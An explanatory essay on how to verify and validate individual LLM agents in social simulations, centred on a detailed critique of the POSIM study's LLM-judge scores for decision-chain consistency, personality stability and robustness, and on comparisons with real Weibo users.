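# Checking the decisions of individual agents in social simulations run on language models: belief-to-action consistency, stable personality and robust choices

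## Simulated people built on language models, and three things to check in their decisions

A social simulation is a computer model of a group of people. Researchers use it to study how rumours, opinions or habits spread, and to test changes that nobody could try on real people. In some simulations, each person is played by a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that produces text for chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The researcher gives the model a description of a person and what that person would just have seen, then asks what the person does next. The simulation program carries out the answer and shows the result to the other simulated people, and the process repeats.

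An agent is one simulated person, whose words and actions an LLM produces. Its persona is the description of the identity, traits and views it has to act out. In each round, the agent receives information and decides what to do, and a run is one complete execution of the simulation. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 agents for 30 rounds, five times per condition, to see whether the family-centred obligations that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China would arise without anyone writing them in. In every round, the agents discussed who should do which work, divided their own labour among three goods, and revised their views of one another.

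### From hand-written rules to text

Simulated societies are much older than LLMs. In a classic agent-based model the modeller writes the rule by which each agent changes. DeGroot's 1974 model of opinion is about as simple as these get: every agent holds a number, and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers around it,

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

where $x_j(t)$ is agent $j$'s opinion in round $t$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives it, with the weights adding up to 1. Let 0 stand for full trust in a restaurant chain and 1 for certainty that it cheats its customers. An agent at 0.8 that gives its own view a weight of 0.5, and two friends at 0.4 and 0.2 a weight of 0.25 each, moves to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55. Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 model adds a limit on whom an agent listens to. With a limit of 0.5 and equal weights, the same agent ignores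 the friend at 0.2, averages with the friend at 0.4, and lands on 0.6.

Rules like these can produce consensus or split a population into camps, but the agents cannot read. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), who simulate public opinion on the Chinese platform Weibo in *POSIM*, argue that such agents cannot take in the details of a real controversy or reason about motives and emotions. LLM agents can at least produce text that responds to those details and includes such reasoning.

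Simulations that use language models lose some of the guarantees of rule-based models. In DeGroot's model, a rule that anyone can read links an agent's new opinion to its old one. An agent's character is a few parameters, which stay fixed unless the modeller changes them. The agents don't read text, so rewording the news cannot affect them. With LLM agents, researchers have to measure whether each of these properties holds.

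### What one agent receives and returns in a round

Lin is an invented agent, a social media user who is suspicious of companies and curious about whatever they keep quiet. Lin reads a post alleging that a popular restaurant chain serves pre-prepared food. Zhang and colleagues simulated a real dispute of this kind from September 2025. Lin roughly fits one of their psychological types, curiosity-seeking, which has the built-in belief that "there must be undisclosed details behind this event".

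POSIM handles a round in three separate calls to the LLM. With invented answers for Lin, they look like this:

| Call | What the LLM receives | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Lin's identity, previous beliefs, new posts, memories of past behaviour, outside news, and a list of human biases to take into account | "The chain is hiding how it cooks"; anger 0.6, surprise 0.5, other emotions near 0 |
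| Desire | The updated beliefs, the posts, and a list of candidate motives | Seek information: very high; vent: medium |
| Intention and action | The beliefs, the desires, the posts by number, and trending topics | Short comment on post 3, sceptical in tone: "Then show us the kitchen" |

The emotions are six numbers between 0 and 1 (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust), and each motive has one of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The LLM chooses Lin's action from among a like, two kinds of repost, and short or long comments and posts. If it returns an empty list, Lin does nothing. The program then publishes Lin's comment where other agents may see it and stores it in Lin's memory.

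By design, the identity text stays fixed for the whole run and the psychological traits hardly change, while emotions and opinions about the event can change every round.

Other projects divide the round into different steps. Ji and colleagues put an emotional and a moral appraisal of the other agents before the decision step. According to Zhang and colleagues, most existing frameworks skip the intermediate stages and prompt the LLM for behaviour directly, which takes less computation but leaves much less to inspect.

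### Belief, desire, intention

The names of these stages come from philosophy. A familiar account explains action by desires and beliefs alone. For example, a person raises an arm because they want a cab and believe that raising an arm will bring one. Bratman (1987) argued that intention is a distinct third attitude, and treated intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans. The running example in Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is a traveller who has decided to fly home on Sunday evening. The traveller must now work out how to get to the airport, and rules out an afternoon limousine because it clashes with a plan to meet a friend. The traveller also doesn't reconsider the flight each time a new consideration comes up.

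The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Bratman's view that an intention involves a commitment to act, which even the strongest desire may lack. On this view, people also tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them. Deliberation takes time, and plans that are always open to revision are of little use for coordinating with others.

Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) turned the scheme into a software design, using an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Beliefs hold the system's information about its surroundings, such as wind and aircraft positions. Desires hold its objectives, which may conflict. Intentions hold its current course of action. The component that ordered the landings kept to its sequence until all the aircraft were down, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. As in Bratman's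 account of stable intentions, a change in the wind did not by itself trigger a recalculation.

LLM simulations have taken over the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues write an agent's decision chain, the recorded sequence of steps within one round, as

$$\text{perception} \rightarrow \text{belief} \rightarrow \text{desire} \rightarrow \text{intention} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

where perception is whatever the agent reads in that round. Something of Bratman's got lost on the way, though. In POSIM's formulas the intention depends on the current round's beliefs, desires and perception. The previous round's intention returns only as a memory, which the LLM may consult when it updates the beliefs. So if Lin resolves in round 2 to keep asking until the chain opens its kitchens, no rule holds Lin to it in round 3. "Intention" here is closer to "this round's choice of action", and a researcher who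 cares whether agents carry out plans over several rounds would need a separate test for that.

An LLM agent's belief is a piece of text, or a field in a data record, that the program pastes into the next prompt. Earlier work also treated beliefs as data. Rao and Georgeff allowed a belief component to be as simple as a variable or a database, and Rao (1996) observed that working BDI systems tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. But in those systems a programmer had specified how the stored beliefs affected the choice of action. In an LLM agent, the belief field is only one part of the prompt, and the model may rely on it heavily or hardly at all.

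Calling the field a belief therefore doesn't show how the model works internally, and neither does a well-phrased explanation. In *Position*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that LLM agents typically assemble their reasons after the fact, from patterns in language. To the objection that people rationalise too, they answer that human justifications, however poor, still draw on memory, values and some model of cause and effect. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it may be too harsh on particular systems, but it is still a good reason not to accept the contents of a belief field as the explanation of what the agent did.

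### Three properties, and how Lin could fail each

Belief-to-action consistency has two parts. Chain completeness means that every step of the decision chain is present and open to inspection. Chain coherence means that each step follows from the steps before it. Suppose Lin's log for a round contains the accusation, the belief that the company is hiding something, a very high desire for information, an intention to repost the company's discount voucher with a heart, and then the repost. The chain is complete because all five steps are there, but it is not coherent because the intention does not follow from the belief and the desire. A sarcastic caption would change that verdict, so this check requires close reading. If the log held only the accusation and the repost, the chain would be incomplete, and nobody could judge how the agent got from one to the other.

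Personality stability means the agent's behaviour keeps fitting its persona across rounds and runs. Lin, a suspicious user, demands to see the kitchen in round 1. By round 10, with no new evidence in the feed, Lin is thanking the company for its openness and advising everyone to wait for official information, much like a customer-service assistant. This is a failure of stability, but a change of opinion alone would not be. If the chain published footage from its kitchens, Lin could search it for tricks and then grudgingly concede the point while staying in character.

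Decision robustness means that the agent's choices stay the same when its input changes in form but not in meaning or anything else relevant to the choice. Researchers test it by making such changes, called equivalent perturbations. For example, one version of Lin's feed reads "Critics accuse restaurant chain of serving pre-prepared food", and another reads "Restaurant chain faces accusations of serving food prepared in advance". If Lin writes an angry comment under one and scrolls past the other, that looks like a failure. "Restaurant chain admits serving pre-prepared food" would not be an equivalent perturbation, because an admission gives Lin a good reason to react differently.

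Random variation complicates this last check. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, point out that an LLM can give different answers to identical inputs, even within one session. Given the same prompt twice, Lin might comment the first time and scroll past the second. The repeat-run disagreement is the rate at which this happens. Without knowing it, we can't tell how much of a difference in decisions comes from a change in wording.

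Zhang and colleagues grouped these checks into a single test of individual agents, but an agent can do well on one and badly on another. An agent that posts "Show us the kitchen" in every round, whatever it reads, is perfectly robust and may look very stable, but its decisions don't depend on its beliefs about the news. Lin could reason coherently within each round while the persona slowly drifts from one round to the next.

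Researchers often use an LLM judge for scoring, which is a language model that receives a record of the agent's behaviour and scoring instructions, then returns a rating. Judges make errors, and some teams limit their use. Ji and colleagues, for example, used an outside judge for one metric and computed the rest directly from the simulation logs.

### Working as designed, and resembling real people

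Even if Lin passes every check, Lin may not behave like a real suspicious customer. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) gives the standard distinction between verification and validation. Verification ensures that the computer program and its implementation are correct, while validation establishes that the model is accurate enough for its intended purpose, within the range of conditions it is meant to cover. For a simulated person, verification means checking whether the agent works as designed, and validation means checking whether it matches real people.

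Zhang and colleagues classify the three checks as verification, which seems right. Coherence compares an agent's action with its own recorded beliefs and desires, stability compares its behaviour with its persona, and robustness compares its choices with each other. None of them compares the agent with a real person. Even when the persona comes from a real user's posts, as in POSIM, the check compares the agent with the description, not with what that user went on to do. Sargent's catalogue of techniques includes closely related checks: following one entity through the model to see whether the logic holds, repeating runs to see how much the output varies by chance, and changing inputs to see what the output depends on.

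Sargent also includes conceptual model validation, which POSIM's two-way split leaves out. This means checking whether the theories and assumptions behind a model are correct and whether its representation is reasonable for the purpose. For example, an agent can go from belief to desire to intention exactly as designed, even if people scrolling through their phones don't follow that sequence before they type.

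There are more specific reasons to expect a gap between the two. Taillandier and colleagues describe how an LLM tends towards an "average persona", producing the statistically expected response, which makes simulated populations more uniform than real ones. They also worry that safety training can make a model less likely to portray aggressive or hostile people. Lin could be coherent, stable and robust and still never insult anybody, even though the real comment threads about the dispute are full of insults.

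In a hypothetical simulation, 100 agents have Lin's persona, and 90 of them answer the accusation with a sceptical comment. Each agent's decision is well reasoned, fits its personality and stays the same when the prompt is reworded. If only 10 of 100 real users with the same profile would have commented, the simulation overstates the reaction by a factor of nine. None of the three checks would detect this error, because each agent behaved as designed.

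Real people are also less consistent than a perfect score implies. Li and colleagues consider the objection that human beliefs are often contradictory, so demanding coherence from agents misrepresents the people they stand for. They reply that they are not asking for perfect consistency, only that an agent's contradictions have a history, like those a person arrives at for reasons. I think the objection still applies to the scoring.

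A higher score is always better in verification, but in validation the goal is to match what real people do. If customers like Lin contradict themselves once a week, an agent that never contradicts itself is a less accurate simulation of them.

How much the gap matters depends on what the simulation is for, and Sargent ties validity to purpose throughout. A researcher who only wants to forecast the number of comments could accept a muddled decision chain, as long as the totals are right on new events. But the chain has to be sound if the researcher wants to know whether an early apology would calm customers like Lin, because the apology works through what the agents believe and want. Totals that matched for the wrong reasons are not a reliable guide once those beliefs change.

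## A complete published test: how the POSIM study scored its agents

Zhang and colleagues published their LLM judge's prompts alongside the scores, so readers can work out what each score measures. Social-BDI, the architecture they propose, came first on all three properties, with a very large lead on belief-to-action consistency, a moderate one on personality and a small one on robustness. The lead on consistency deserves the most suspicion, because the judge's instructions gave credit for components that only Social-BDI has.

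### From four layers of belief to a comment

Social-BDI stores an agent's beliefs in four layers. The identity layer is fixed and covers who the user is and how they present themselves. The psychological layer changes slowly and holds a few traits, such as Lin's conviction that companies hide things. The other two layers, which change faster, hold opinions about the event and the six emotion scores.

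Each agent starts as an imitation of a real Weibo user. Zhang and colleagues took its identity from the user's profile and old posts, and matched its traits against a ready-made list. They extracted its opinions with an LLM-run interview and estimated its emotions from recent posts. All the material dates from before the simulated period.

In symbols, the calls for belief, desire and intention are:

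$$
\begin{aligned}
B_t &= f(B_{t-1}, P_t, M_t, \Phi)\\
D_t &= g(B_t, P_t)\\
I_t &= h(B_t, D_t, P_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

$B_t$, $D_t$ and $I_t$ are the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions in round $t$. $P_t$ is what the agent reads, $M_t$ is what the program retrieves from its memory, and $\Phi$ is a list of human biases to imitate. For ordinary users, the list includes confirmation bias, herd mentality and reacting with emotion before reason.

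Between the belief call and the desire call, the program multiplies every emotion by $e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time elapsed and $\lambda$ sets how quickly emotions fade. If $\lambda \Delta t$ were 0.1, Lin's anger would drop from 0.6 to 0.54.

In the intention call, the LLM first picks an action and a target, such as a short comment on post 3. It then chooses an emotion, a stance, a style and a narrative strategy. For Lin these might be anger, opposition to the chain, sarcasm and a call to action. It writes the text only after making these choices. The program logs every decision.

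The program keeps the identity text fixed but doesn't protect the slow layer in a comparable way. The published prompt, a simplified version, has the LLM return a list of traits every round without telling it to keep them mostly unchanged, so Lin's suspicion lasts only if the LLM includes it in the list each time.

### Four ways to run the same user

For the test of individual agents, Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 users at random and ran each for 12 rounds. They compared four methods under identical conditions:

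| Method | Model | What happens in a round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-Nothink | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One call: the role description and feed go in, behaviour comes out |
| Direct-Think | Qwen3-8B | The same single call, but to a model that reasons before it answers |
| Chain-of-thought (CoT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One call, in which the model works through beliefs, desires and then behaviour |
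| Social-BDI | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Three calls, with the results of each passed to the next |

The comparison between chain-of-thought and Social-BDI is the most informative because both use the same model and go through the same stages. The main difference is that chain-of-thought does this in one call and Social-BDI in three. But Social-BDI still gets extra computation along with its extra structure. A control with three calls but no beliefs or desires (for example, draft, revise and publish) would have helped to separate the effects of computation and structure.

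Direct-Think is harder to interpret because it changes the model as well as the amount of reasoning. It scored below Direct-Nothink on personality and robustness, by 0.030 and 0.026, each about a tenth of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability cannot substitute for an explicit architecture, but gaps this small are weak evidence for that. They also didn't run Social-BDI on Qwen3-8B, so Social-BDI's advantage might shrink or grow with a better model. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026.

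The test's twelve rounds gave each agent more decisions than the average agent made in POSIM's full simulations, though the busiest agents may have made more than twelve. The full simulations ran for 276 to 1,140 steps, but most agents are inactive in most steps. The simulation about a public figure's luxury earrings needed 26,295 LLM calls for 1,530 agents. At three calls per decision, the average agent made about six decisions. The same calculation gives about seven for a dispute over a harassment report at a university library and two for the restaurant dispute.

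### What the judge had to rate

For chain consistency, the judge receives the agent's identity, its psychological beliefs and the record of its decisions. It gives four whole-number ratings from 0 to 5, each with a short justification:

- **Completeness:** does the decision show a verifiable chain from perception through belief, desire and intention to action?
- **Emotional dynamics:** do emotions fade when nothing happens and intensify after a provocation?
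- **Motivation and behaviour:** do the agent's actions trace back to "independently modeled cognitive motivations", and do the strengths of its desires fit the actions it takes?
- **Information integration:** does the agent's state have "an independent update mechanism" for new information, or does new information simply overwrite what was there?

The motivation rating is the main measure of chain coherence. The emotional dynamics rating is more about whether the agent's feelings follow psychological theory.

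The judge scores personality in two steps. It first reads the agent's record over all the rounds and infers a profile consisting of a first-person description of identity, three to five psychological beliefs, some behavioural tendencies and a baseline for each emotion. It then compares this profile with the original and rates the similarity of identity, traits and behaviour from 0 to 1. If Lin has spent 12 rounds demanding to see kitchens, the judge should be able to infer from the posts that Lin is suspicious and curious.

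To test robustness, the team changes the agent's input by reordering the recommended posts, adding or removing one or two of them, or lightly paraphrasing background information. The judge compares the original decision with those made under the changed inputs and notes whether the type of action, the target or the emotional tone changed. It then gives three ratings from 0 to 1 for how stable the core decision is, how firmly the agent's beliefs anchor it, and whether any changes look like sensible adaptations or random noise.

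Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ratings into a single number for each property.

### The scores, and how large the differences are

These are the published results, given as means plus or minus standard deviations:

| Property (scale) | Social-BDI | Chain-of-thought | Direct-Think | Direct-Nothink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain consistency (0–5) | 4.64 ± 0.48 | 3.09 ± 0.29 | 1.75 ± 0.43 | 1.47 ± 0.50 |
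| Personality stability (0–1) | 0.661 ± 0.215 | 0.516 ± 0.272 | 0.448 ± 0.269 | 0.478 ± 0.263 |
| Decision robustness (0–1) | 0.695 ± 0.213 | 0.541 ± 0.356 | 0.603 ± 0.299 | 0.629 ± 0.240 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the difference in chain consistency between Social-BDI and chain-of-thought is statistically significant (p < 0.001). With 500 agents per method, even small differences can be this significant. For example, Social-BDI's robustness lead over Direct-Nothink is only 0.066, but that is more than four times its standard error if the agents are independent.

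The size of a difference is more useful, and the usual way to compare sizes across different scales is to divide by the standard deviation. With equally large groups, the standardised difference is

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a method's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. For chain consistency against chain-of-thought, this gives 1.55 / 0.397, or about 3.9. The calculation assumes that the published deviations describe the spread across agents, which Zhang and colleagues do not state.

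In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) cites the common benchmarks of 0.2 for a small difference, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, and warns that they are arbitrary. A more intuitive measure is the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, it equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. Scores with fixed limits don't quite follow one, so the percentages below are approximate. Each row compares Social-BDI with the best of the other methods:

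| Property | Best other method | Difference in means | Standardised difference | Chance that a Social-BDI agent scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain consistency | Chain-of-thought | 1.55 | 3.9 | Nearly 100% |
| Personality stability | Chain-of-thought | 0.145 | 0.6 | 66% |
| Decision robustness | Direct-Nothink | 0.066 | 0.3 | 58% |

If every method used the same 500 users, which seems likely, a paired analysis would be better. It would take each user's difference in score between two methods, then divide the average of those differences by their spread. As Lakens explains, that spread depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

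### Why the chain score is so far ahead

A standardised difference of 3.9 requires a wide gap between methods and very little variation among the agents within each method.

When scores are whole numbers, the mean sets a lower limit on the standard deviation. The deviation is smallest when all scores are identical or take two consecutive values, as Heathers, Anaya and colleagues explain in *Recovering data from summary statistics* (2018). If a share $p$ of agents scores one point higher than the rest, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The mean for chain-of-thought is 3.09, which would result if 9% of agents scored 4 and the rest scored 3. The standard deviation would then be $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.91} = 0.286$, which rounds to the published 0.29.

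All four methods fit this pattern:

| Method | Mean | Smallest possible deviation | Published deviation | Implied scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-Nothink | 1.47 | 0.499 | 0.50 | 53% score 1, 47% score 2 |
| Direct-Think | 1.75 | 0.433 | 0.43 | 25% score 1, 75% score 2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.09 | 0.286 | 0.29 | 91% score 3, 9% score 4 |
| Social-BDI | 4.64 | 0.480 | 0.48 | 36% score 4, 64% score 5 |

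Most likely, each agent received one whole-number score, and nearly every agent within a method got one of two neighbouring scores. If the team had averaged the four ratings, agents could have received scores like 3.25, and four exact matches would be a remarkable coincidence. The pattern also supports the assumption that the deviations describe individual agents, since it would not be expected from averages over whole runs.

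On this reading, about 455 of the 500 chain-of-thought agents scored exactly 3. The agents represented different people and made up to 12 rounds of decisions with a small language model, so some should have reasoned well and others badly. The judge seems to have graded mostly the method rather than each agent's reasoning.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where ten LLMs rated selections of story elements. Two of them put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. When the team excluded those two, the judges' apparent tendency to favour their own selections disappeared. POSIM's judge used most of the scale across the four methods, but within each method its scores barely differed between agents.

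The rubric may explain these scores. Suppose Lin reads the accusation and comments "Then show us the kitchen", once under direct prompting and once under Social-BDI. Both logs contain the post and the comment, but the Social-BDI log also contains a belief, a table of emotions, a desire for information rated "very high" and an expression strategy. Anyone on Weibo would see the same comment in both cases. But the judge has to look for independently modelled motivations, desire weights and an independent update mechanism, and Lin has none of these under direct prompting. Under chain-of-thought prompting, Lin writes out beliefs and desires but doesn't produce them independently, which fits a score in the middle.

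Even the rating for emotional dynamics favours the proposed design. Agents score well if their emotions gradually fade without new stimuli, and Social-BDI has a line of code that makes them fade.

Completeness is worth wanting, but a reader can confirm that Social-BDI records every step by looking at the program, without 500 agents and a judge. It was still unclear whether the recorded steps follow from each other, and a score that mixes this with the presence of the right components can't show whether they do. Such a score may be higher because the agent records more steps. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly warns that better ratings of simulated people may reflect more polished language rather than more valid behaviour.

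### The personality score mixes behaviour with inner states

Zhang and colleagues describe the personality profile as inferred from behaviour alone, but the prompt refers to the user's "complete behavioral and cognitive trajectory". Its listed inputs include the agent's emotional state in each round as well as its posts and interactions.

This matters because the methods don't produce the same records. Social-BDI outputs six emotion values every round, while a directly prompted agent outputs only behaviour. If the judge was given those values for Social-BDI and nothing equivalent for direct prompting, it had more evidence about the Social-BDI agents. It would be worse if the "cognitive trajectory" included the psychological beliefs, because the judge would then be comparing the original traits with a copy of them. The published prompt doesn't show how much of this happened.

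The score is also a poor measure of stability over time, because the judge forms one profile from all the rounds together. The score is closer to a measure of how recognisable the persona is. If Lin is suspicious for nine rounds and sounds like a customer-service assistant for the last three, the judge could still infer a mostly suspicious person and give a high score. An agent that is equally bland in every round would score low despite being perfectly steady.

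The study also reports no baseline for its scores. Two Weibo users angry about the same restaurant will have similar profiles, so comparing an agent with someone else's persona might well give a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4. Without that figure, it's hard to judge whether 0.661 is good. The team also had real users' posts and could have checked how well the judge recovers a profile from them.

Still, the personality prompt is fairer than the chain prompt, because it has no line for the method's name and gives no explicit credit for separate modules. The improvement over chain-of-thought with the same underlying model is modest and believable, though some of it may come from the additional emotional data.

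### The robustness score depends on changes that matter

Reordering posts or paraphrasing background information can leave a situation essentially the same, but adding or removing posts changes what the agent knows and can respond to. If the program removes two posts at random from POSIM's default feed of ten recommended posts, there is a one-in-five chance that it removes the post Lin commented on. Lin then has to do something else, and the judge has to decide how much that counts against Lin.

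Reordering the feed could make an unchanged choice look like a new one, unless the program translated the post numbers before passing the decisions to the judge. Agents identify their target by its number in the feed, so the same post could be number 3 in one version and number 7 in another. The judge's prompt includes the decisions but not the feeds.

The rating for sensible adaptation partly makes up for all this, because an agent can change its decision and still get credit. But it also means that a robustness of 0.695 can't be read as agents making the same choice 69.5% of the time. The study would have been more informative if it had reported separate figures for each kind of change and used a program to compare the action and target directly.

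The prompt also has a line for the agent's "Cognitive architecture type", which the program fills with the method's label. The judge is therefore told which method it is scoring when it rates how firmly beliefs anchor the decision. Chae and colleagues showed judges identical selections described either as the judge's own or as another language model's, and the description alone changed average ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 5% to 10% of the scale's range. Social-BDI's robustness lead over direct prompting is similar in size, at about 7% of its scale's range. The tasks and labels differ, though, so this doesn't establish that the label produced the lead.

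Reading the judge's explanations would probably not expose such an influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. Labels giving the source of an answer (human, LLM or unknown) shifted the judges' choices but almost never appeared in their explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often an agent's decision changes when the same input is run again, so some of the changed decisions might have occurred with unchanged input. POSIM deliberately adds randomness by slightly varying the LLM's sampling settings so that agents don't all sound alike. It is unclear whether this was switched on during the robustness test.

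Their explanation for chain-of-thought's low robustness isn't convincing either. They suggest that reasoning within a single call lacks a stable state to anchor the decision. But direct prompting also uses a single call with no explicit belief state, and it scored higher (0.629 against 0.541). Perhaps a longer chain of reasoning gives small changes more opportunities to alter the result, but the test can't distinguish that from other possible causes.

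### Nobody knows who the judge was

Zhang and colleagues describe the judge only as an LLM with fixed hyperparameters, meaning its settings stayed the same throughout. They don't name the model or compare its ratings with those of human raters. They mention manual validation, but for the settings that control when agents are active and how posts are recommended.

Unless the judge model is named, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly or check whether the judge belongs to the same model family as the agents. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated agents with emotions, used three judges from different families (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and measured how similarly they ranked the results. Three judges can still share a mistake, but readers can see whether the ranking depends on one of them.

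### The comparison with real Weibo users

POSIM's other experiments compare simulated activity with real posts instead of using the LLM judge. They are stronger evidence for the architecture, although they test something different.

One is an ablation, in which the team removes a component and observes what gets worse. They ran it on the luxury-earring event. The first measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real mix of actions,

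$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two mixes and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Identical mixes give 0. If real users wrote 60% comments and 40% reposts while agents wrote 80% and 20%, the result would be about 0.02 with natural logarithms.

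The other columns cover irrational speech, which a program identifies by keywords, the variety of the vocabulary, average sentiment, and the structure of the interaction network:

| Version | Action mix: divergence (lower is better) | Irrational speech: similarity (higher is better) | Vocabulary: difference (lower is better) | Sentiment: difference (lower is better) | Network: similarity (higher is better) |
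| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full POSIM | 0.193 | 0.790 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.895 |
| Without beliefs | 0.258 | 0.706 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.861 |
| Without desires | 0.267 | 0.682 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.853 |
| Without intention planning | 0.237 | 0.728 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.858 |

Removing any of the three stages made every one of these measures worse. This is decent evidence that the stages contribute something, and since no judge scored these measures, a preference for elaborate records could not have skewed the result. The claims about what each stage contributes are weaker. Zhang and colleagues credit intention planning with lexical diversity and the quality of the network, yet removing desires harmed both more than removing intention planning did. They report no repeated runs or error margins for the ablation, so small differences between the versions may be noise. Even the full system's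 mix of actions is some way from that of real users, with a divergence of 0.193.

Removing a stage also removes its instructions. The belief prompt tells ordinary users to consider herd mentality and emotion-first reasoning, and the desire prompt offers emotional venting as a motive. Without these prompts, agents would probably sound calmer even if their recorded beliefs had no particular influence on their actions. The ablation therefore supports using the prompts and calls as a whole, but it doesn't show that Lin's comment followed from Lin's belief.

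A separate experiment addresses that question more directly. The team changed the psychological beliefs of some agents partway through the earring simulation. Priming every agent to think rationally lowered the share of negative emotion to 0.571, from 0.844 in the control condition, while priming every agent for empathy raised it to 0.878. Changing the belief text clearly had an effect, but emotions are themselves part of the belief record, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the step from belief to action.

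Zhang and colleagues also ran direct prompting and chain-of-thought inside the full simulation, on all three events. Social-BDI matched the real action mix best each time, with divergences of 0.193 for the earrings, 0.073 for the library and 0.148 for the restaurant. Between the other two methods, a much better score for the decision chain did not come with more realistic choices of action. Chain-of-thought had a chain score of 3.09, against 1.47 for direct prompting, but its action mix was further from that of real users on the earrings (0.394 against 0.289) and the restaurant (0.293 against 0.244), and only slightly closer on the library (0.229 against 0.237).

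## Planning the test: the claim, the logs, the comparisons and the random variation

As POSIM's results showed, a better chain score doesn't guarantee more realistic behaviour. How useful the score is depends on what the researcher wants to claim, so it helps to write the claim down before choosing any checks.

### Three kinds of claim

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three tiers. An exploratory probe suggests hypotheses or illustrates something that might happen. A mechanism claim explains why a collective outcome occurs. A policy claim evaluates an intervention and needs the strictest testing, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

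Their scheme grades the robustness of whole simulations. The right-hand column below extends it to individual agents, using the restaurant dispute as the example:

| Claim | Example | Robustness evidence that Ye and colleagues ask for | Checks on individual agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory probe | Sarcasm might keep the dispute alive | The result does not come from a single prompt, model or random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | Read a sample of decision chains, repeat some decisions on identical input, try a second wording |
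| Mechanism claim | The dispute lasts because suspicious users take silence as guilt | Stronger checks on personas, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurement | Measure coherence and personality stability, change the belief to see whether the action changes, reword the decisions that matter to the mechanism |
| Policy claim | An apology within six hours would halve the angry comments | The highest standard | All of the above on several models, plus a comparison with how real customers respond to apologies |

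The lowest tier is the least controversial. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are optimistic about the method, hold that LLM simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. For stronger claims, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) distinguishes two strategies. The first uses better prompts or further training to try to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones, but it lacks the statistical guarantees that confirmatory research usually needs. The second collects some human data and uses it to correct the simulated results. Even perfect scores on the three agent checks cannot replace this human data.

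Some critics would stop at the lowest tier because agents aren't people, so their output isn't evidence about people, however robust it is. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use simulations to test policies, and that claims that survive an audit deserve more weight than those that don't. That ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much weight the surviving claims deserve, because a model can misjudge angry customers in the same way under every wording.

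In their audit procedure, the researcher lists the planned changes before running anything, decides which ones ought to matter, and writes down which results would uphold the claim. This is worth copying even in a small study. Real customers might react differently to an apology from the founder than to one from a press office, so a different result limits where the claim applies. But if the result changes when Lin's persona is written as a table instead of a paragraph, that points to an artefact of the implementation, because the format shouldn't matter. In their game experiments, reformatting a persona changed cooperation enormously with some models and hardly at all with another, so a claim about "LLM agents" in general needs evidence from several models.

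### Sound agents do not make a sound society

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, found that papers often support claims about the society with evidence that shows only that the agents work. They also distinguish reproducing a phenomenon from explaining it, using an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a simulation could match the rise and fall of the restaurant dispute through a process that has nothing to do with suspicion.

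*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, 15 of them using nothing else. This category is broader than "believability", as it is sometimes described, and includes ratings by researchers, crowd workers or LLMs as well as loose comparisons with well-known social patterns. Larooij and Törnberg regard tests of internal consistency, such as the three agent checks, as verification.

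One reason good agents may add up to a bad society is that interaction changes their behaviour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, showed that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the size of the group. So testing Lin alone, or in a group of ten, may be a poor way to predict how Lin will behave among a thousand others.

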